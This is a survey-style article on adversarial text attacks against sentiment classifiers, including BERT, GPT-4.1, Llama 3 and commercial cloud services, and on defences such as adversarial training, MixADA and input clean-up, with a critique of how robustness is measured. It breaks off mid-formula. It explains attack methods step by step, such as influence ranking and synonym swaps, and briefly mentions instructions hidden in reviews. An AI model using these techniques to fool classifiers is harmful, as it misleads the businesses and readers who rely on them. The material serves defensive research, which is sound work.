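# Defences against adversarial text in sentiment analysis: adversarial training and input preprocessing

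## Sentiment classifiers and the attacks made on them

Sentiment analysis is the task of determining, from a text alone, whether its writer's opinion is favourable or unfavourable. A sentiment classifier automates this by giving a film review, product review or tweet a label, usually "positive" or "negative". Cloud providers such as Google and Alibaba sell this as a service, and companies use it to follow what customers write about them. Someone who wants a hostile review to count as praise therefore has a reason to reword it so that the classifier labels it positive while people still read it as hostile.

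### From words to a label

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word, or piece of a word, with a word vector (also called an embedding), a list of numbers learned in an earlier round of training on a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. One version of GloVe, a widely used set of ready-made vectors, has 300 numbers per word. The network combines the vectors of the whole text into one score per label. The scores add up to 1, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. An attacker who can see these scores can tell whether a change to the text moves the model towards a wrong label well before the predicted label changes.

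The models common in this literature differ mainly in how they combine the vectors. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters along the text, each of which responds to certain short runs of words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the text word by word and keeps a running memory; a BiLSTM does this in both directions. Google trained BERT, released in 2018, to fill in missing words in a large collection of text. BERT gives each word piece a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence, and researchers turn it into a sentiment classifier by training it further on labelled reviews. Researchers also still test on the older networks. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, tests a new defence on a CNN and a BiLSTM with 300-number GloVe vectors.

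Large language models need no special training for the task. The prompt in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) contains the review and asks for "positive" or "negative". However, such a model can answer with a label it wasn't offered. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that is offered six emotions and answers "Happy", which is not one of them.

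Two datasets are used often. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews for training and another 25,000 for testing. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives their average length as 229 words, and *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 215. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences from film reviews, with 6,920 for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing in the usual split. Its sentences come from an older collection known as MR, where Guo and colleagues count 20 words per text. The difference in length matters because an attacker who may change 15% of the words can change about 32 in an average IMDB review but only 3 in an SST-2 sentence, where a single adjective may express the whole opinion.

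### What makes a text adversarial

Suppose a classifier $f$ gives a text $x$ its true label $y$. An altered text $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \geq \tau,$$

where sim is some measure of similarity and $\tau$ a threshold that the attacker or the experimenter sets. Papers fill in the second condition in different ways. Guo and colleagues compare the vectors that a sentence encoder computes for the two texts. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, turn the condition round and allow a distance of at most 0.15. Wang and colleagues stop altering a text once its similarity to the original drops to 0.94.

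All of these are proxies for the requirement that a human would still give $x'$ the label $y$. No formula captures that requirement, so the only way to check it is to ask people. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 altered reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. Guo and colleagues had 10 volunteers label 50 altered texts per attack and test set. For their own attack, the volunteers agreed with the original label 90.6% of the time on IMDB but only 70.4% of the time on MR, where the reviews are short. A fair share of the successful attacks on short texts therefore probably changed or blurred the review's meaning, and a classifier that changes its label on such a text has not clearly made a mistake.

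### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients that show which change to the input raises the model's error fastest. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

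Some black-box attackers see the classifier's score for every label, while others see only the winning label, which according to Guo and colleagues is all that most commercial services return. To avoid sending hundreds of suspicious queries, an attacker can also build the altered text on substitute models and then try it on the real target, hoping it will fool the target too.

Grey-box attacks lie in between. Vázquez-Hernández, Morales-Rosales and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks*, a survey devoted to sentiment models, describe one by Xu and colleagues from 2021: the attacker uses the classifier to train a text generator, and from then on the generator produces altered reviews without it. (The same survey files the attack of Alzantot and colleagues under white-box. That looks like a slip, since it needs only the scores.)

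### Swapping words

Most word-substitution attacks follow the same routine. The attacker first ranks the words by influence, for instance by deleting each word in turn and noting how far the score of the true label falls:

$$I(w_i) = F_y(x) - F_y(x \setminus w_i),$$

where $F_y$ is the score for label $y$ and $x \setminus w_i$ is the text without its $i$-th word. For the most influential word the attacker then lists synonyms, tries each one, and keeps the swap that hurts the true label most. If the label has not flipped, the next word on the list gets the same treatment, until the label flips or the text has drifted too far from the original.

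Wang and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "Mike hate this awful food". The model they probe gives a probability of 0.06 to the label furthest from the sentence's meaning. Deleting "hate" or "awful" raises that probability most, so the attack ranks these two words first. It replaces "hate" with "abhor", the synonym that raises the probability most, and then moves on to "awful". This method needs many queries on long texts. Guo and colleagues report that TextFooler, a standard attack of this type, needs an average of 733 queries for an IMDB review and 110 for an MR sentence.

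The best-known example of a flipped review comes from a variant of this routine. Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labelled 90% of the unaltered IMDB test reviews correctly. Their attack skips the ranking and picks words at random, with a preference for words that have many synonyms. For each word, it finds the 8 nearest neighbours among word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together, and discards any that are too far away. It then keeps the 4 that best fit the surrounding words according to a language model, and chooses the one that most raises the classifier's score for the wrong label. The attack does this 60 times to get 60 altered versions of the review. To produce the next generation, it combines pairs of versions, favouring those that come closer to the wrong label. Each new version takes its words at random from the two in its pair, and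 then undergoes a further swap. The attack fails if no version has received the wrong label after 20 generations.

One of the reviews complained of terrible acting, a terrible plot and a terrible choice of actors, and the LSTM classified it as negative with 78.0% confidence. The attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". The LSTM then classified the review as positive with 59.8% confidence. No reader would take the new version for praise, although "regarded" makes the English slightly broken. It is unclear why the LSTM treats "horrific" as so much less negative than "terrible", but perhaps the word also appears in positive reviews of horror films.

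The attack flipped the classifier's verdict on 97% of 1,000 correctly labelled reviews of at most 100 words, changing 14.7% of the words on average. The same swaps without the genetic search flipped 52%. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from searching well among combinations of harmless-looking changes.

### Misspelling words

Character-level attacks alter the spelling of words by dropping a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, inserting a space or substituting a similar-looking character. People can still read the text easily, but a model with a fixed vocabulary may treat a misspelled "terrible" as an unknown word and so lose the word that best indicates the review's sentiment. A spell checker can find many of these changes, though it would not detect an attack that replaces "terrible" with "horrific", which is correctly spelled.

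Typos alone do little unless the attacker chooses them for their effect on the classifier. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) applied a preset series of changes to a few spam messages ("netw0rk" for "network", extra spaces, a polite closing phrase) without searching for the most damaging ones. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, still recognised every message as spam. The experiment was tiny and tested spam rather than sentiment, but its result is consistent with those for word swaps.

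Papers on defences mostly test against the same few attacks:

- **DeepWordBug** (2018) ranks words by influence and then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts single characters in the top ones.
- **TextBugger** (2019) tries four character edits and one swap for a nearby word on each important word, and keeps whichever works best.
- **PWWS** (2019) chooses synonyms by combining how much a word matters to the model with how far the swap shifts the label's probability, as *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) explains.
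- **TextFooler** (2020) goes down the ranking and puts in synonyms whose word vectors lie close to the original's.
- **BERT-Attack** (2020) has one BERT model propose replacements that suit the context, for use against another that serves as the classifier; *Breaking BERT* (2025) gives its victims' average accuracy afterwards as below 10%.

### Newer models and other languages

The attacks also work on newer models than the 2018 LSTM, which is weak by today's standards, or at least on those that researchers have attacked. The attack success rate in the table is the share of texts whose predicted label the attacker changed.

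| Study | Model attacked | Texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | IMDB | 87–93% |
| Guo and colleagues | a GPT-4o-mini model | MR | about 71% |
| Liu and colleagues | Google Cloud's sentiment service | Yelp reviews | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Alibaba Cloud's sentiment service | Yelp reviews | 64.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3 (8B) | Yelp reviews | 65.0% |
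| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, one try per text | SST-5 | 50.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1, five tries per text | SST-5 | 80.7% |

The figures for language models need some discounting. SST-5 has five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", and Wang and colleagues count a change from "very negative" to "negative" as a success, though this is a much smaller error than mistaking a very negative review for a very positive one. Guo and colleagues had to change 22% of the words in Yelp reviews to fool the GPT model, compared with 8% for BERT, and 20% compared with 14% on MR, with the same number of queries. Their volunteers judged only the texts made against BERT. They often disagreed with the original label on MR even for those texts, and would probably have disagreed more often for the heavier rewrites.

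There is also good evidence that larger models shrug off changes that someone tuned to a smaller one. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91.9% of the IMDB reviews that Guo and colleagues had altered to mislead BERT, hardly fewer than the 93.3% it managed on the originals. Liu and colleagues get their much better transfer by building each text against four different models at once and, for the two cloud services, allowing ten tries at the target. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, is the newest model in these rewording experiments, so how the strongest models of late 2026 would fare is open. (Hiding an instruction to the model inside the review, which *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tests on models up to GPT-5, is a different kind of attack.)

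Outside English, the attacker can exploit features of the script. Arabic has diacritics, small vowel marks that everyday writing mostly leaves out. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, trained five BERT-type models on tweets without diacritics and then inserted some into the test tweets. AraBERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 2%. The accuracy of MARBERT, which its developers had already trained on a large and messy collection of tweets in many dialects, fell only from 99% to 94%. Replacing conjunctions with near equivalents lowered AraBERT's accuracy to 36% and barely affected MARBERT's.

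Paraphrasing whole tweets lowered all five models' scores to between 11% and 28%. This result is hard to trust because the paraphrases, which came from a summarising model, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.39 to the originals. Many of them may no longer have expressed the original opinion.

### Where a defence can act

Defences fall into three types, which correspond roughly to the three main groups in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022). In adversarial training, developers show the model altered texts with their correct labels so that it learns to ignore the alterations. Most of the work that the survey covers takes this approach, although Alzantot and colleagues tried a simple form of it against their own attack and found no benefit. Input preprocessing leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans up the text first,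 for example by correcting spelling or restoring words that look out of place. Certified robustness methods prove, for a given text, that no alteration within a stated set can change the label.

For sentiment models in particular the balance is different. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues review five defences, and four of them work on the input:

- a word recogniser by Pruthi and colleagues, which turns misspelled words back into real ones before the classifier sees them;
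- the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), which gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code;
- DISP, which estimates for each word how likely it is that someone tampered with it, and replaces the suspects;
- TextFirewall, which flags a text when the words that weigh most in it point to a different sentiment from the model's label.

The fifth is the defence in the grey-box work by Xu and colleagues, who trained a copy of the classifier on the original reviews and the altered ones from their generator. None of the five offers a proof. Vázquez-Hernández and colleagues also criticise current defences for relying on knowledge of how the attacker changed the text, which defenders seldom have in practice.

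## What counts as restoring the correct classification

A defence restores the correct classification if the defended model gives an altered review the original's correct label. Researchers measure how often this happens by attacking the model with and without the defence and comparing the results. Papers make this comparison in different ways, and some apparent gains shrink or disappear when the figures are made comparable.

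### Four measures

Most papers use some or all of the measures that Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) define in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a comparison of defences under the same attacks:

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test texts that the model labels correctly.
- **Accuracy under attack** is the share of test texts that the model still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to alter each one.
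- **Attack success rate** is the share of texts first labelled correctly whose label the attacker manages to change.
- **Number of queries** is how often, on average, the attacker submits some version of a text to the model.

If all the figures cover the same texts, the attack success rate $S$ ties the two accuracies together:

$$A_{\text{attacked}} = A_{\text{clean}} \times (1 - S).$$

For an undefended BERT on IMDB, Li and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 92.1% and a success rate of 88.8% for TextFooler. Multiplying 92.1% by the remaining 11.2% gives 10.3%, which is the accuracy under attack that they report. (They define the success rate as a share of all texts "attempted", which could include reviews that the model gets wrong from the start. The arithmetic works only if the attacker skips those.)

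In this calculation, a review that the model mislabels before any attack counts against its accuracy under attack. *S-GBT* instead takes its 1,000 attacked texts only from those that the model first labelled correctly. Its CNN scores 92.3% on IMDB under PSO, an attack that searches many combinations of swaps at once, but only 79.4% on clean reviews. The score under attack can be higher only because the two figures cover different texts. As a share of all reviews, the 92.3% comes to about 73%.

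This choice can change which defence ranks higher. In the same test GBM, an older defence, scores 84.3%, eight points less than the new one. But its clean accuracy is 90.2%, so it labels about 76% of all reviews correctly under attack, which is more than the new defence does. The ranking also reverses for the CNN under the other two attacks in the paper, assuming the paper's definition applies to every method it lists. For the BiLSTM, which loses little clean accuracy, the new defence scores higher on both measures.

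Alzantot and colleagues had good reason to leave out texts that the classifier already got wrong, since its ordinary mistakes would have distorted the measurement of their attack. Someone who runs a defended classifier, however, cares about all the reviews. A classifier that labels every review "positive" gets every negative review wrong, but no attack can change its labels. Its attack success rate is therefore zero, and its accuracy under attack, counted only over texts it first got right, is 100%.

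The number of queries measures the attacker's effort. TextFooler averaged 488 queries per IMDB review against Li and colleagues' undefended BERT and 837 against a BERT retrained on adversarial examples. Part of that rise probably comes from failed attacks, in which TextFooler works through the whole review before stopping. Accuracy under attack depends on how many queries and word changes the attacker is allowed. An attacker with unlimited queries gets through almost any defence, so Li and colleagues allow at most 50 queries per word of the text, or about 10,000 for an average IMDB review. They also let the attacker change no more than 10% of the words.

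### The recovered share

A rise in accuracy under attack from 10% to 19% nearly doubles the figure and still leaves four reviews in five mislabelled. The recovered share, which is this reference's own calculation from published figures, sets the gain against what the attack took away:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{defended}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ and $A_{\text{attacked}}$ are the undefended model's accuracies on clean and attacked text, and $A_{\text{defended}}$ is the defended model's accuracy under the same attack. A value of 0 means that the defence recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 100% means that it raised accuracy under attack to the undefended model's clean accuracy. The value is negative if the defence lowers accuracy under attack.

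Take the retrained BERT again. Its accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 19.0%, compared with 10.3% for the undefended model, so

$$R = \frac{19.0 - 10.3}{92.1 - 10.3} = \frac{8.7}{81.8} \approx 11\%.$$

Retraining recovered about 11% of the accuracy lost to the attack, and clean accuracy barely fell, from 92.1% to 91.9%. Both accuracies under attack were measured on samples of 1,000 reviews, so with sampling error alone, the true share recovered could be anywhere from roughly 7% to 14%.

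The recovered share means little without the defended model's clean accuracy. IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so a classifier that labels every review positive scores 50% on clean text and under any attack. The formula would still credit it with recovering 49% of the loss, over four times as much as the retraining did.

Comparing recovered shares from different papers is also risky. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, also attacked BERT on IMDB with TextFooler, but their undefended models were only 2% to 3% accurate under attack, compared with the 10.3% above. The two teams used different test reviews and probably different limits on the attacker.

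### Fixed attack sets and adaptive attacks

The quickest way to test a defence is to alter a set of texts once, against the undefended model, and then run the defended model on this fixed attack set. But an attack like TextFooler stops at the first version of a text that flips the label. That version usually lies just on the wrong side of the undefended model's boundary between positive and negative, so another model with a slightly different boundary may well label it correctly, even without a defence.

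Si and colleagues measured this effect by training a BERT classifier on IMDB, attacking it on 488 test reviews and keeping the altered texts. The attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 97.3% to 3.5%. They then trained BERT again with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. The new model had no defence, yet it labelled 76.6% of the fixed attack set correctly, a recovered share of 78%. When they ran TextFooler again, this time against the new model, its accuracy dropped to 1.6%. A third model gave nearly the same results. On the short sentences of SST-2, the apparent recovery from changing the seed was smaller, at 46%.

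Any gain on a fixed attack set therefore has to be larger than the gain from changing the random seed. The same problem also weakens Guo and colleagues' GPT-4o result as evidence of robustness, since they had altered those reviews to mislead BERT. According to Si and colleagues, several papers on defences tested with fixed sets, as did the paper that introduced PWWS. Some papers did not make clear which procedure they had used, so Si and colleagues had to email the authors.

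Running the attack again for each model removes this problem, but scores can still vary between training runs. Three undefended versions of RoBERTa (a variant of BERT with longer pretraining) that differed only in their random seeds scored 16.0%, 27.5% and 17.2% on IMDB under PWWS. A ten-point gain against PWWS on a few hundred reviews could therefore be noise. Under TextFooler, the same three models scored within two points of each other.

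An adaptive attack goes further than a rerun, because the attacker knows the defence and plans around it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examines an image-recognition defence that blends each picture with others before the model classifies it. Under attack, the model alone had an accuracy of 42.5%. With the blending, it reached 63.4% against an attacker who was unaware of the defence, and about 57% against a first adaptive attack. A better adaptive attack, which calculated its changes through the whole blending step, reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the model alone.

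This mistake is especially easy to make with input preprocessing, because a researcher can let the attack finish its search on the classifier alone and only then clean up the resulting text. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested a clean-up step this way in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* and cut the success rates of several attacks to about 5% or less. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, including the clean-up step, and leave that test to future work.

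Even an attack on the whole system may make a defence look stronger than it is. Most standard attacks rely on small changes in the classifier's scores. If a defence makes those scores jump between nearly 0 and nearly 1, the attacker can no longer use them to find harmful rewordings, which may be as common as before. Li and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the apparent strength of defences that take a majority vote over several versions of a text.

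### Is the original label still correct?

Under all of these measures, a label is correct if it matches the label of the original text. If an attack changes the opinion the text expresses, the original label is wrong for the altered text, but a defence that restores it is still counted as successful.

The main early evidence that altered reviews keep their original sentiment is a user study by Alzantot and colleagues, in which 92.3% of the answers matched that sentiment. Nobody in the study labelled the unaltered reviews, so we cannot tell whether the other 7.7% reflects damage by the attack or ordinary disagreement between readers. The volunteers also rated how much each altered review differed from its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). Alzantot and colleagues call the average rating of 2.23 a small difference, but it is not far below the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

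Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced TextFooler in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, likewise reported that their attack preserves meaning, grammar and the label that people give. Studies that checked such claims have mostly found less support for them. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), which combines automatic measures with human judgements, finds that most attacks fool the classifier but often produce unnatural language and don't properly preserve the label.

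Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that the wording of the question put to human judges matters, because people may call two long texts "similar" merely because few words differ. The researchers instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot's genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, and many readers would probably also call the altered review negative.

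Hauser and colleagues had crowd workers judge single word swaps, shown with a few words of context. They counted a swap as valid if its average rating was at least "somewhat agree" that the meaning survived. From the share $q$ of valid swaps and the probability $p(i)$ that an attack changes $i$ words, they estimated how many successful attacks consist of valid swaps only:

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

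With $q$ at about 24% for TextFooler, an attack that changes three words has just over a 1% chance of passing. They conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks in their experiments do not preserve meaning. The formula wrongly treats the swaps as independent, and it rejects a whole review for one doubtful swap, even one unrelated to the reviewer's opinion.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked the swaps against WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, instead of using human judges. PWWS takes its replacements from WordNet regardless of which sense the writer meant, so "recommend" in a film review can become "urge", which fits only another sense of the word. Of 26,600 swaps that PWWS made in news stories, 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense and 75.4% were synonyms in a wrong one. In TextFooler's attacks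 on IMDB reviews, 88% of the swaps were neither WordNet synonyms nor other forms of the same word. This test is harsh, since a swap can leave the opinion intact even if WordNet doesn't list it as a synonym.

These results concern meaning, but a sentiment label can stay correct even when a text's meaning is considerably damaged. Replacing "emaciated" with "lanky" in a film review makes the review less sensible but no more positive. The best evidence on the label itself comes from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), which surveyed 378 people about film and Yelp reviews altered by nine attacks. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts, without seeing two versions of the same one. Their answers matched the original label for 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

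Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. That figure overstates the damage, because participants also disagreed with the official label on 11% of unaltered texts. The attacks account for the other 17 points. The 28% is also an average, and the rate varies widely between attacks. The table compares their results with the swap ratings of Hauser and colleagues for the four attacks that both teams studied.

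| Attack | Swaps rated as keeping the meaning | Altered texts that people gave the original label |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE, a close relative of BERT-Attack | 3% | 55.4% |
| None (unaltered texts) | – | 88.8% |

Both studies rank the attacks in the same order, but they give very different impressions of TextFooler. Few of its swaps keep the exact meaning, yet people assigned the original label almost as often as they did for unaltered texts. Accuracy under TextFooler is therefore a fair measure of what a sentiment defence restores, while accuracy under BAE is a poor one because people did only slightly better than chance on its texts. Against BERT-Attack or PWWS, even a perfect defence should not fully restore clean accuracy.

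The survey covered only texts of up to 50 words. In a full IMDB review, the opinion usually shows in many places, so a few bad swaps should do less harm. But a stronger defence forces the attacker to change more words. Si and colleagues report that PWWS replaced 37% of the words in IMDB reviews to attack an undefended RoBERTa and 60% to attack one of their defended versions. Hardly anyone would consider a review the same after 60% of its words were replaced, so some of the attacks counted as beating that defence probably shouldn't be counted.

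### Stricter limits on the attacker

Defenders of these attacks can argue that bad examples are easy to filter out. TextFooler requires a minimum similarity between the vectors of the old and new word, and between vectors for the surrounding passages, and researchers can raise both thresholds. Morris and colleagues used human ratings to find thresholds at which people agree that the meaning survives. This raised the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way) and the minimum sentence similarity to 0.98. They also rejected any swap in which a grammar checker found a new error.

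People then rated the altered IMDB reviews at 4.06 out of 5 for preserving meaning, up from 3.41. The attack success rate against an undefended BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The limit on word similarity caused most of this drop. Removing it raised the success rate on IMDB to 87.1%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 15.0%. Replacing TextFooler's search with a more thorough genetic search raised the success rate on MR only from 10.6% to 12.0% and took over 160 times as many queries.

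Hauser and colleagues found that even the old thresholds block many attacks when enforced properly. TextFooler compared each new version of a text with the previous version, so small changes could add up to a large difference from the original. When the researchers compared every version with the original instead, the attack's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 49.2%.

The similarity filters are crude, though. Chiang and Lee replaced words with their opposites and found that sentence similarity fell no more than it did for synonyms. This is a serious weakness in sentiment analysis, where swapping a word for its opposite can reverse the correct label. Word similarity handles opposites better, because the vectors TextFooler uses come from a method that pushes them apart. This probably explains why people could still label TextFooler's texts, while BERT-Attack and BAE, which check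 only sentence similarity, damaged the texts more.

Very strict limits also favour swaps that change only a word's form. In an example from Morris and colleagues, BERT changes its label when "Skip the film" becomes "Skip the films". Chiang and Lee object that such swaps are mostly ungrammatical and that the grammar checker misses them. In sentences where they had deliberately made more than four verbs ungrammatical, it found about one error on average. For a sentiment classifier, however, these swaps may be the fairest adversarial examples, since no reader would judge the reviewer's opinion differently because of a plural.

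The strict thresholds also exclude good examples. Hauser and colleagues point out that their raters accepted a number of swaps that fall below the thresholds. The true rate at which a careful attacker could fool BERT on IMDB is therefore probably between 14% and 85%. At 14%, a BERT with 92% clean accuracy would keep about 79% under attack with no defence, and even a perfect defence could restore only the remaining 13 points.

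## Retraining on adversarial examples

The simplest way to defend a classifier is to show it the kind of text that fooled it. Developers do this in four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled reviews in the usual way.
2. Run an attack such as TextFooler on reviews from the training set, and keep the altered versions that change the classifier's label.
3. Give each altered review the label of its original, and add it to the training set.
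4. Train again on the enlarged set.

Doing this once is called adversarial data augmentation. The added texts then stay the same, so they may miss weak points in the retrained model. Another method is to attack the training reviews again before every epoch (one pass through the training set), so that the new examples always target the current model. This is closer to adversarial training in the strict sense, though many papers use that name for both methods. Neither method takes much programming now, because *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) provides a software package with 16 published attacks and ready-made modules for retraining on their output.

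The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the original label still fits the altered review; otherwise, step 3 adds wrong labels to the training data. The second is that what the model learns from the altered reviews generalises to those an attacker writes later. The second assumption failed in the first well-known test on film reviews.

### A thousand added reviews

Alzantot and colleagues used their genetic attack to make 1,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews, added them to the training set and trained a new LSTM from scratch. The new model labelled nearly 100% of the added examples correctly. However, it was no more robust than the original model on the test reviews. They call the experiment preliminary and give no figure for the attack on the retrained model.

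Their explanation is that the attack produces too many different alterations, and a count supports this. The attack considers 8 neighbours for each word and may change at most 20% of the words, and the reviews in the experiment had at most 100 words. That makes up to 20 changed positions. With 8 choices at each of them, one review has

$$8^{20} = 2^{60} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{18}$$

variants. The language-model filter keeps only 4 of the 8 neighbours, which still leaves $4^{20}$, or about a trillion. Both figures take the 20 positions as given, but the attacker can also choose them, in about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the general formula for an attack without a cap on changes: a text of $N$ words with $M$ substitutes for each has $(M+1)^N - 1$ altered versions, because each word can also stay as it is. The retraining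 showed the LSTM one version each of 1,000 reviews.

The number of possible variants can't be the whole explanation, because there are also far more than $10^{18}$ possible film reviews, and the LSTM had learned from 25,000 of them to label 90% of new ones correctly. It wouldn't need to see every variant if it learned, for instance, that "horrific" is about as negative as "terrible". There are far fewer single swaps than combinations of swaps, but 1,000 reviews with around 15 changes each contain at most about 15,000 single swaps, and many of those involve words like "kids" that carry little sentiment. The LSTM probably memorised the added reviews instead of learning which words are interchangeable.

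### One round with stronger models

Retraining on adversarial examples also helps BERT a little. Jin and colleagues added the altered MR training sentences that had fooled BERT to the training set, retrained the model and ran TextFooler again. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%. Clean accuracy was 86.0% before retraining, so retraining recovered about 10% of the accuracy lost to the attack, close to the 11% for the retrained BERT on IMDB in the previous section. TextFooler also had to change 21.0% of the words in each sentence on average, up from 16.7%. Jin and colleagues don't report clean accuracy after retraining.

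The PWWS paper reported more encouraging results with a CNN on IMDB. Accuracy on adversarial examples kept rising as more altered reviews, up to 4,000, were added to the training data, and clean accuracy improved too. But adversarial accuracy was measured on a fixed attack set. Si and colleagues, who ran the attack anew against every model, found that plain augmentation recovered only 1% to 7% of the accuracy lost to TextFooler. Against PWWS, it recovered 16% in one case and between −5% and 2% in the other three.

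The tests with new attacks show little sign that adding more examples helps, as it should if the number of variants were the main obstacle. Si and colleagues varied the share of training reviews that they attacked, from 5% to 20% on IMDB and from 25% to 100% on SST-2, and more examples did not reliably increase robustness. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification*, used far more examples, adding one TextFooler version for each of about 407,000 Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks. Their LSTM's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 73.6% to 74.5%, a recovered share of 4%.

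### Mixing examples

Si and colleagues' own method, MixADA, recovers considerably more. It adds adversarial examples as before and also trains on blends of two texts, a technique called mixup:

$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two training texts with labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, blending a positive review with a negative one gives the label "70% positive, 30% negative". Words cannot be averaged, so the method averages the vectors that BERT computes for the two texts in one of its upper layers. Either text may be original or altered. *Adapters Mixup* (2024), a follow-up that blends add-on modules of the model, notes that training on adversarial examples alone is a limiting case of such blending, with $\lambda$ at one end of its range.

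The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent, with the attack rerun against each model. The mixup columns show the version that averages one vector per text.

| Model and texts | Attack | No defence | Augmentation | Mixup alone | MixADA | Share recovered by MixADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 17.4 | 16% |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 24.2 | 25.8 | 32.0 | 60.9 | 50% |
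| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 6.4 | 12.5 | 22.3 | 49.2 | 47% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 28.1 | 24.8 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 39% |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 17.4 | 16% |
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.8 | 27.2 | 22.5 | 31.5 | 22% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.4 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 16.8 | 13% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 28.4 | 25.3 | 31.5 | 41.9 | 20% |

The random variation between training runs seen in the previous section is too small to explain the gains on IMDB. In the TextFooler rows, the attack changed only 14% to 16% of the words in the defended models' reviews, so the gains there do not depend on heavily altered texts. Clean accuracy fell by about one point at most.

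Si and colleagues attribute the gains to coverage, because the blends fill in some of the space between the few altered texts. But an attacker could not submit a blend of two vectors as text, and mixup without any adversarial examples helped RoBERTa on IMDB more than augmentation did. Part of the benefit therefore probably comes from a smoother change between "positive" and "negative", which leaves fewer places where a small rewording changes the label.

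### New examples in every epoch

Si and colleagues also tried generating new adversarial examples against the current model in each epoch, using RoBERTa on SST-2. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 28.8% under PWWS and from 16.8% to 7.7% under TextFooler, which removed nearly all of MixADA's gain over the undefended model. They suspect that the model is so easy to fool in the first epochs that it learns little from the examples made against it.

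Yoo and Qi avoid this problem in their method, A2T ("Attacking to Training"), by training for one epoch on clean reviews first. Three epochs with adversarial examples follow. Before each of these, they shuffle the training set and attack it until the successful attacks amount to 20% of its size. The model then minimises

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha\, L(\theta, A(\theta, x, y), y),$$

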